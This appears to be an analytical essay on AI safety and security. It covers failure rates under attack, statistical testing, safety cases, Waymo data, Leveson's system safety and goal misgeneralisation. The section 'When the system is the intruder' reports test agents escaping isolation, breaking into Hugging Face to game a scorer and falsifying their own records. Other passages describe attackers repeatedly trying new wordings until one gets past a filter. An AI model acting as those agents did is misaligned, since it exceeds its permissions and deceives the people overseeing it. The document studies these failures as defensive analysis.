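Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between accidents and attacks with a message protected by a checksum. In a simplified version, Alice sends Bob the number 250, followed by the sum of its digits, 7, as a check. If noise on the line turns 250 into 260, the digits add up to 8, and Bob knows that something has gone wrong. But a thief who wants Bob to read 950 can send 14 as the check. To stop the thief, Alice and Bob need to compute the check with a secret key, so that nobody else can produce the right one for a new message. The checksum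 in Lin and colleagues' example catches far more accidents than a sum of digits, but a thief can recompute it just as easily.

A second way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of the harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) associates safety with harm that a system might cause to its surroundings, and security with protecting the system from malicious outsiders. *Safety and Robustness* uses both distinctions. Even with these distinctions, definitions of AI safety still vary. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes one that covers only unintended behaviour and another, from Wikipedia, that includes misuse.

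If someone hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it, Lin and colleagues call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. That sounds right, but it is hard to reconcile with their definition of safety, because the hijacker intended the crash. Considering only the designers' intentions would not help. Designers never intend an attack to succeed, so every harmful attack would be a safety failure, and intention would no longer separate safety from security. Qi and colleagues have a better solution. They apply the two words to different points in a causal chain, which begins with a security failure and ends with harm that falls under safety.

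Safety and security can also require opposite behavior from the same component. An electronic lock on an office door should open in a fire but stay shut against burglars, so its designers must decide whether it opens when the power fails. If it does, a burglar can get in by cutting the power, but if it stays shut, a fire that burns through the cable can trap people inside. A camera that opens the door when it detects smoke does not solve the problem, because a burglar can make smoke to trigger it.

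Doors have a simple solution, a mechanical bar that always opens them from the inside and a lock that controls entry from the outside. This works because the people escaping are inside and the burglars are outside. Many AI systems have no such separation. The hospital's fallback to a fixed checklist protects patients from some of the model's mistakes, but it also lets anyone who can feed in abnormal readings turn the model off. Lin and colleagues note a similar conflict over transparency, since publishing how a model works helps people find its mistakes but may also show attackers where it is vulnerable.

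A stolen model fits neither distinction well. Suppose a thief copies a model that finds weaknesses in software and uses it to break into other companies' computers. The model is as accurate, reliable and robust as before, and the better it is in these respects, the more damage the thief can do. The owner's copy still works and nobody has altered it, so only confidentiality has failed. Yet the victims had no dealings with the owner. This is not a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definition, because the thief intended the harm.

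The theft is clearly a security failure, but calling it one doesn't show how serious it is. Qi and colleagues observe that AI security "sometimes focuses less on the type of downstream harm" than on protecting particular systems. A company deciding how heavily to guard its model has to know what a thief could do with it, which depends on the model's abilities. Guarding the file is also not enough, because a paying customer might do the same harm without stealing it.

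### Why failure rates mislead

Engineers usually estimate reliability from a sample of cases, assuming that future cases will resemble the sample. An attacker has an incentive to make that assumption false.

Suppose the hospital buys a filter that blocks letters with hidden instructions, and in tests it misses 1 hostile letter in 10,000. If 100 hostile letters a year arrived at random, the hospital could expect one miss a century. But an attacker with a copy of the filter can keep trying new wordings at home. If each wording has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* wordings does is:

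1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 63 per cent after 10,000 attempts and 95 per cent after 30,000, which take a little over eight hours at one a second. The attacker then sends only the wording that worked, and a filter that always treats the same text the same way misses every copy. The test figure was correct for letters like those in the test, but it does not apply to letters an attacker has chosen because they get through. This attacker was guessing blindly, and one who learned from near misses would probably need fewer attempts.

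Backup systems lose much of their value for the same reason. Two filters that each independently miss 1 letter in 10,000 would together miss 1 in 100 million random letters. But an attacker who can test the filters separately, find a trick that gets past each one, and combine both tricks in one letter needs only about 20,000 attempts on average.

Defences whose robustness has been measured have the same weakness. Attacks on the 98 robust photo classifiers that Bunzel compared on CIFAR-10 turned roughly 39 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones. An attacker with only one photograph would fail more often than not, but with five to choose from, the chance that at least one attack works is about 92 per cent if the outcomes are independent. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could find out in advance which photograph works.

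A typical cryptographic key has 2^128 possible values, about 3 × 10^38. If the method is sound and the key was picked at random, an attacker has no reason to try one value before another. Trained models have no comparable protection, because their mistakes follow patterns that an attacker can look for.

Evaluators could report the effort an attack takes instead of a failure rate, for example that a skilled team needed three weeks to get past a filter. This is more informative, but it goes out of date as attackers get better tools. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. So a developer who assumes that only a few customers have access to a capable hacking model may have to revise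 that assumption within half a year.

### When the system is the intruder

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, and many of those that set out to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR also found small-scale falsifications by agents of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

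OpenAI's agents were fairly safe if safety means protecting the system from the world. In METR's account, no outsider stole their parameters, poisoned their training data or shut them down. The agents themselves broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a failure of Hugging Face's security and of the isolation around the agents, but it had little to do with the agents' own confidentiality, integrity or availability.

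The incident is also hard to classify by intention. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, which would make it a safety failure. But the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and for Hugging Face it was an intrusion like any other.

Lin and colleagues defend their distinction partly by arguing that accidents and attacks require different tools, such as checksums for noise and cryptography for thieves. The break-in suggests that the choice of tools depends less on malice than on whether something is searching for a way past the defence. The thief and the agents both search for one, while noise does not. The hacking test had a defence like Alice's, a code that generated the secret text each agent had to capture to prove it had succeeded. Within hours, the agents worked out how to reproduce it. A failure rate measured in runs where agents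 had no reason to cheat would be a poor guide to the rate in runs where they did.

Leslie's definition requires security of the AI system itself, which is different from protecting a company and its neighbours from the company's own AI agents. Such protection is sensible and does use the methods of security, which has always dealt with insiders. Lin and colleagues include insiders among possible adversaries. A company can treat its agents as a bank treats staff with access to the vault, by limiting what each may do and keeping records that they cannot alter.

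### The renamed institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. On 14 February 2025 the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute, a name meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

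The institute's examples concern protecting the public from people who use AI maliciously, whether or not the AI systems themselves are secure. Bezombes and colleagues distinguish such malicious use from the cybersecurity of AI. Security in this sense differs from Leslie's fourth objective.

The institute's remit changed less than its name. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) added that the team had never centred on bias or free speech, which other parts of the department handled. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and gave the institute a part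 in dealing with both. On its website, the institute still describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". It has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in "under the guise of national security". The department's list of tasks for CAISI does not include the word "safety". CAISI was to help industry develop voluntary standards and to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare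 American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The British announcement has no task similar to this last one.

The centre has since changed its name again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September describes an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with the president's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". By early November the centre had become CAISSI. Its task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

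The centre's circumstances have changed more than its tasks. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political interference in the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

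The centre's task list covers "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company. The centre's newer work may be broader. NIST has announced key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they broke in.

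## How much can be shown before deployment

Dependability in its original sense requires trust to be justified, and the most obvious justification is a record of passed tests. Such a record can support a claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, but it isn't feasible to run enough tests to support a claim of less than once in a billion.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its booking agent sends fewer than one letter in 1,000 to the wrong patient. If each letter independently has a chance *p* of going astray, the chance that *n* letters all arrive correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The hospital needs a test so long that an agent with a failure rate right at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

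(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs 2,995 letters without a mistake. If there is one mistake, it needs about 4,740 letters in total.

The 95 per cent confidence means that an agent worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. The chance that the hospital's own agent is good enough may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what people knew about the agent before the test.

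The rule holds only if the test letters are a random sample of the letters the agent will handle in use and somebody notices every mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the usual benchmarks for AI systems are not statistically valid tests, so developers can't simply apply the rule to a benchmark score.

### Driverless miles

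Failures that kill people have to be much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance (RAND, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

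That distance would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough" for the public. To demonstrate a hundredfold reduction, the cars would have to cover 27.5 billion miles without a death.

Driverless taxis have covered almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas by the end of June 2026. The total three months earlier was a little over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet has probably passed 275 million since June.

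| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The rates for serious injury or death correspond to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and other researchers can repeat the analysis. The analysis covers surface streets but not freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

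These figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show that Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles without a death. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance.

The miles also came from cars already in service, so they don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's point about evidence before release. Before releasing new software, Waymo relies on other methods, including simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but much weaker evidence about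 mistakes that only software would make, because records of human crashes don't include them.

### Two arguments from 1993

The problem is older than driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years for one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

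Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to track how a program improves as engineers correct its bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 corrections. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

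The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But it is hard to show that the failures are independent. Suppose independence predicts that two given versions will fail together once in 10 billion hours, but they actually do so once in 10 million. Engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

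Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. If testers begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is:

*n* / (*n* + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000.

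Both arguments show only that testing can't establish this level of reliability, not that software can't reach it. Both concern extremely low failure rates and assume that testers know nothing about how the system works inside. Butler and Finelli also assume that tests run about as fast as real use. They calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. A model that decides each morning whether to close a flood barrier might be testable this way if the simulated mornings are realistic and somebody can judge its answers quickly. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

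Knowledge of a system's design also changes how much a run without failures can show. Suppose engineers have studied the design thoroughly enough to be 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that *n* hours without a failure then justify expecting another 10*n* failure-free hours. Even under the worst assumptions about the remaining 5 per cent, the chance of a failure in that time is about 4 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if the engineers had known nothing about the design.

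This lets engineers extend their confidence in stages. They might test for 10,000 hours to justify 100,000 hours of service in the first year, then use that year's record to justify the next. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects that the earliest users run the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but accept this as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

Most of the benefit comes from the initial 95 per cent confidence, which alone limits the chance of any failure to 5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot have such confidence in a neural network, because nobody understands in enough detail what its millions or billions of parameters do.

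### Updates and new surroundings

A test record describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Suppose Waymo released new driving software, and it covered 10 million miles without a serious crash. By the zero-failure rule, this would show only that its serious crash rate is below 0.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas have a rate of 0.21, so the new software would need about 14 million miles of its own without a serious crash to show that its rate is lower.

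Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, explaining that splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. This is reasonable if each release resembles the one before. A change to the passenger's screen should leave nearly all the old evidence valid, but retraining the network that detects pedestrians may not, because it may alter the network's response to any image.

New surroundings weaken the evidence in a similar way. Let *p* be the failure rate in familiar conditions, *q* the rate in new ones, and *s* the share of cases that are new:

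Overall failure rate = (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*

Even if the hospital has shown that *p* is below 0.1 per cent, it knows nothing about *q*. If 1 per cent of next year's letters are of a new kind, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent, eleven times the limit the hospital demonstrated. Waymo's record has a similar gap, since the areas it covers get hardly any snow.

### Chance and ignorance

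The 95 per cent figure allows for chance but not for ignorance. An agent that misdirects exactly one letter in 1,000 will occasionally handle 3,000 letters without a mistake, and the rule keeps the probability of this to 5 per cent. Statisticians call this uncertainty from chance "aleatory". They call uncertainty from ignorance, such as not knowing whether next year's letters will resemble this year's, "epistemic". More tests of the same kind reduce ignorance only about the tested conditions.

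Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe how the two kinds of uncertainty combine in an automatic emergency brake. Lens flare distorts its camera images, and manhole covers cause false radar reflections. Engineers can measure how often each happens, but they cannot specify the right response to a situation nobody has imagined, and the traffic around the car may change after they finish the design. The training data may also be unrepresentative, and nobody can say exactly how the network will generalise from them. A confidence interval calculated from test drives does not account for any of these unknowns.

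Underspecification is a kind of ignorance about a model that occurs when several different models fit the training and test data equally well. Suppose an engineer trains a pedestrian detector twice, from different random starting values, and both versions find all 3,000 pedestrians in the test photographs. One has learned the shape of a person, while the other relies partly on the pavement or crossing under the person's feet, which appears in every photograph. If a driver climbs out of a broken-down car on a motorway, the version that relies on pavements may miss the driver.

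The zero-failure rule gives both detectors the same result, and that result is correct for scenes like those in the test. More photographs of the same kind will never distinguish the detectors. Photographs of people far from any pavement could, but the engineer would first have to suspect that pavements matter. Underspecification also makes updates riskier, because retraining may replace one detector with the other without changing the test score.

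### Narrower conditions and simpler guards

If testing cannot establish that a learned component is reliable enough, engineers can try to depend on it less. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "dependability perspective" and contrast it with a "trustworthiness perspective", in which engineers try to justify confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. They see the two as ends of a spectrum and work near the dependability end.

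How much assurance a system needs depends on the harm its failure could cause. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, as rough guides, that "weak" assurance supports failure rates of about 1 in 1,000, "modest" assurance 1 in a million, and "strong" assurance 1 in a billion. Statistical testing may be enough for many everyday uses of AI, which need only weak assurance, but aircraft and cars need strong assurance.

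Designers can depend less on a component by restricting the conditions in which it is used. Driving on a freeway is easier than driving in a city, so a manufacturer might allow its software to drive only on freeways. This reduces the number of hazards and the share of unfamiliar cases, but it requires a reliable way to detect when the car has left the permitted conditions. Sometimes designers can remove the difficult task. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists.

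Another way is to add a guard, a simpler component that checks the system while it runs and intervenes if something is wrong. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back at the boundary. Engineers can verify both by established methods, so they don't need to know why the AI system flew towards the boundary.

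Multiplying a guard's failure rate by the main system's can overstate the guard's benefit, because it assumes that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that this assumption cannot be tested at very low failure rates. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, avoid measuring how often two channels fail together. They extend an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that suits a guard simple enough to be free of faults. The pair can fail only if the main system fails and the guard contains a fault. Whether the guard contains a fault does not vary from one use to the next, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the main system fails once in 10,000 uses and there is a 1 per cent chance that the guard is faulty, the chance that the pair fails on a given use is at most one in a million.

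A car is harder to guard than a drone because the guard has to perceive the road. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. A guard that checked the car's planned movements against the same software's data about the road would have had the same faulty information.

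Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose several layers. A conventional emergency brake, which does not use machine learning, provides the assurance. But such brakes are crude. If the main system identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake may register only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. So they add a safety system between the two, with its own AI perception, which might change lanes early to avoid the box. Nobody can give strong assurance for this middle layer, but it only has to make emergency stops rare enough for people to tolerate. Nuclear power stations similarly have a limiting system that usually acts before an emergency shutdown is needed.

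The last layer is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that braking cannot prevent every kind of accident, and they cite American tests in which emergency brakes did not help against sideways collisions at junctions. They suggest using several specialised guards, such as one for dense traffic and another for highways, with a simple detector to choose between them. This seems plausible, but it is still a proposal, and they call for engineers to build and evaluate such systems.

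### Safety cases and monitoring after release

All this evidence has to support a decision to release the system, and a safety case sets out the reasoning. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car will not collide with pedestrians more often than the agreed limit", and breaks it into narrower claims that together imply it. Each narrower claim rests on further claims or on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "assurance case", which also covers properties other than safety.

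The structure helps reviewers find the gap between what a team measured and what it concluded. For example, a test in heavy rain may or may not support the claim that rain does not hide pedestrians from the car. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to search for facts that would overturn the argument. They also want the argument to be deductive, so that the top claim must be true if everything below it is.

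Koopman objects that no argument about a self-driving car can be deductive, because nobody can fully predict what happens on open roads. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers can include the unpredictable part in the argument as a stated doubt, then monitor it or accept the risk. This makes the doubt visible without reducing it. A safety case that assumes "we have identified all the important hazards" may be deductively valid and still reach a false conclusion, because the assumption may be false.

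Monitoring after release tests such assumptions. If a safety case claims the car keeps at least a metre away from pedestrians, engineers can record every time it comes closer. Frequent breaches by one car may mean it has a dirty sensor, while frequent breaches across the fleet may mean the safety case is wrong. These events are much more common than collisions, so they give an earlier warning. Airlines also report minor incidents, and regulators can order repairs or ground a type of aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

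Monitoring helps more when failures come from a few relatively common faults than when they come from many rare ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system and can repair them. They will have seen only about 1 per cent of those in the second, so even perfect repairs would leave its failure rate almost unchanged.

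### Systems without a fixed purpose

A general-purpose model has no agreed set of uses to draw a random test from. Its developer could sample 3,000 of last month's requests and find no failures. But if one request in 10,000 was about drug doses, the sample probably contained none of them, and the result would be little help to a clinic that wants to use the model only for that purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can assure such a model without knowing what it will be used for.

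They also doubt that developers can solve the problem with guardrails built into the model itself. If the model misunderstands a situation, guardrails that depend on the same understanding will probably fail too. They recommend that developers provide interfaces where other companies can attach external checks, such as human review, a different model or a set of written rules. Their pessimism comes partly from a belief that language models lack any real model of the world, a view that recent progress has made much harder to defend. But the argument for external checks depends only on the premise that nobody can yet show, by examining a model's insides, that its serious failures are rare enough.

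Restricting the conditions of use works for a general-purpose model only when someone limits the model to a specific purpose. A clinic that uses the model as a medical adviser can block questions about chemical weapons, because a medical adviser has no need to answer them, but a developer who sells the same model to everybody cannot restrict it to medicine.

Guards are useful where they can check a result or an action without information about its purpose. A conventional program can check a mathematical proof or prevent an agent from spending more than £100, however the model arrived at its output. Such checks remain useful as models become more capable, although Bloomfield and Rushby note that a checking tool may be unable to analyse a very original design. Other harms depend on context that a guard may not have. For example, a request to rewrite an essay can look the same whether the user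 is improving their own English or disguising plagiarism. Even a suitable guard can fail if the system searches for ways round it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they got past the barriers meant to isolate them.

Developers can still make a safety case for one hazard at a time, for example by arguing that an agent cannot alter its own records. They cannot credibly claim that a model is safe for every use, because nobody can list all the uses. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that the evidence AI developers offer does not match the risks they describe. They suggest that a threat to human existence would call for a failure rate of about one in a trillion, yet developers mostly rely on red teams, people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving.

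Monitoring after release works best for general-purpose AI, because it does not require anyone to predict every use. Bloomfield and Rushby want governments and citizens' groups to watch for slow effects on society, such as rising unemployment, as well as for technical failures. Monitoring depends on people being able to recover from the failures they learn from. It cannot justify releasing a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible, although records of near misses might reveal the danger in time.

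## Whether a dependable system is a safe one

Suppose a developer could show beyond doubt that a system was accurate, reliable, secure and robust. To conclude that the system was safe, the developer would need an argument of roughly this form:

1. AI systems cause harm by malfunctioning.
2. Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness prevent malfunctions.
3. Therefore, a system with all four qualities is safe.

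Leslie never states this argument, and mostly describes the four qualities as means to safety. But anyone who defines safety by these qualities relies on the argument, and also on its converse, that a system lacking any of them is unsafe.

A simple formula makes the assumptions easier to see. Let *f* be the share of uses in which the system malfunctions, meaning that it doesn't do what its specification requires. Let *M* be the average harm from a malfunction, and *W* the average harm when the system works as specified:

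Average harm per use = *f* × *M* + (1 − *f*) × *W*

Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness lower *f* but rarely bring it to zero, so they reduce malfunctions rather than prevent them all. The argument also relies on the assumption that *W* is zero. If *W* is above zero, a perfectly dependable system still does harm, and if *W* is greater than *M*, a more dependable system does more harm. If *M* is zero, a system can malfunction constantly and still be safe.

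### Harm from systems that work

For many machines, *W* is close to zero. A lift that works properly hurts nobody, so its owner can reasonably treat safety as avoiding breakdowns.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable behaviour and loss of human control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* explains the category as systems that fail or operate outside their intended parameters. Malicious use and systemic risks can arise without any such failure. One systemic risk is the effect on jobs, and a translation program that makes no mistakes will replace more translators than one that makes many.

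Suppose a betting company trains a model to predict when each customer is most likely to place another bet, and sends an advertisement at that moment. The model could be accurate, reliable, secure and robust, and addicted customers would lose more money the better it worked.

Even if safety is only about accidents, accidents can happen when every part of a system does its job. A defender of the argument might use "safety" in this narrower sense and call lost jobs and gambling debts social problems. That use is reasonable, and engineers have long followed it.

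### An accident without a failed part

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that neither safety nor reliability implies the other. She uses "reliability" in the usual engineering sense, judging a system by whether it meets its specified requirements. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, there has been an accident, but the brakes have not failed, because their requirements did not include stopping a car in that distance.

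Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. According to the investigators, the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, and the movement produced brief false signals in the leg sensors. These signals were normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the lander had touched down, so their program shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air, and it crashed.

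The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to one that begins with a broken component. More reliable parts would not have helped, since perfectly reliable software would also have shut off the engines.

Something similar could happen at the hospital. Suppose its diagnostic model has to label a patient "unclear" whenever its confidence is low, and its booking agent has to offer an appointment to every patient labelled "ill". Both do this without mistakes. But nobody has given the agent a rule for patients labelled "unclear", so the patients the model is least sure about never see a doctor. Testing the model or the agent alone would find nothing wrong.

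A system can be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. Measuring reliability at that level would count the lander as a failure, because its job was to land, but it would miss the danger in Leveson's example of a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Leveson distinguishes requirements, which come from a system's mission, from constraints, which limit how the system may pursue that mission. The plant meets its requirement to produce chemicals but violates the constraint against poisoning its neighbours.

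Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, apply the same idea to employees. People who do their jobs very reliably can still compromise safety if those jobs serve another goal. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA's management told shuttle employees that safety came first, but the agency also gave them all a screensaver that counted down to a milestone in building the International Space Station.

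Leveson therefore treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem" (quoted in *System safety*, 2018). Engineers start with a constraint and ask what enforces it. For the hospital, the constraint might be that no patient goes two weeks without a decision from either the model or a doctor, and the control might be a weekly list of patients still waiting for one. The list would include the "unclear" patients even if nobody had foreseen how the software would lose them.

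### A dependable tool in the wrong hands

Suppose a fraudster uses a language model to write letters that seem to come from the hospital and ask patients to pay a fee. Nobody has hacked the model, and it fluently writes what its user asks for every time. If it garbled one letter in five, the patients who received those letters would probably keep their money. Here *W* is greater than *M*, so every improvement in reliability helps the fraudster. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary of the experts' assessment, lists malicious use among the real-world harms for which evidence is increasing, with cyberattacks as the example.

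The usual objection is that the user is to blame. A kitchen knife isn't defective because somebody commits a murder with it, and a shop could honestly call it safe if the handle doesn't come off. This seems right for knives, but a language model can decline a request, and many developers train their models to refuse to help with crimes. If a developer's specification requires such refusals, writing the fraudulent letters is a malfunction, and the four-part definition covers it after all.

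But the definition covers misuse only because this developer decided to forbid it. Another developer could release the same model without that rule. The model would then meet its specification more easily, so the definition would imply that it was safer, which would be strange given that its developer had only required less of it.

### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can also keep all its skills when conditions change, but use them for something its designers don't want. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent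 still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

In another of their games, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. Newer agents can have a related weakness. A language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) solved every puzzle that required a key to open a door, but keys that served no purpose also influenced its behaviour.

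The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in every training level. When the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term in its title only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The distinction between this failure and ordinary incompetence matters for the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions help the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively, so work that would normally improve performance in new conditions can do harm.

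Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that ordinary training can leave such goals in place. Their example is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes, and a mouse can earn at most one point per maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. After release, if the cheese is usually somewhere else, the mouse will usually miss it. The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

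Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analysed a remedy in which an adversary chooses the training mazes, looking for those with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner will soon face only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes. However, the designers must be able to generate mazes that reveal a misgeneralised goal, and the reward must be correct in those mazes. In experiments, existing versions of the method made misgeneralised goals less common but did not always prevent them.

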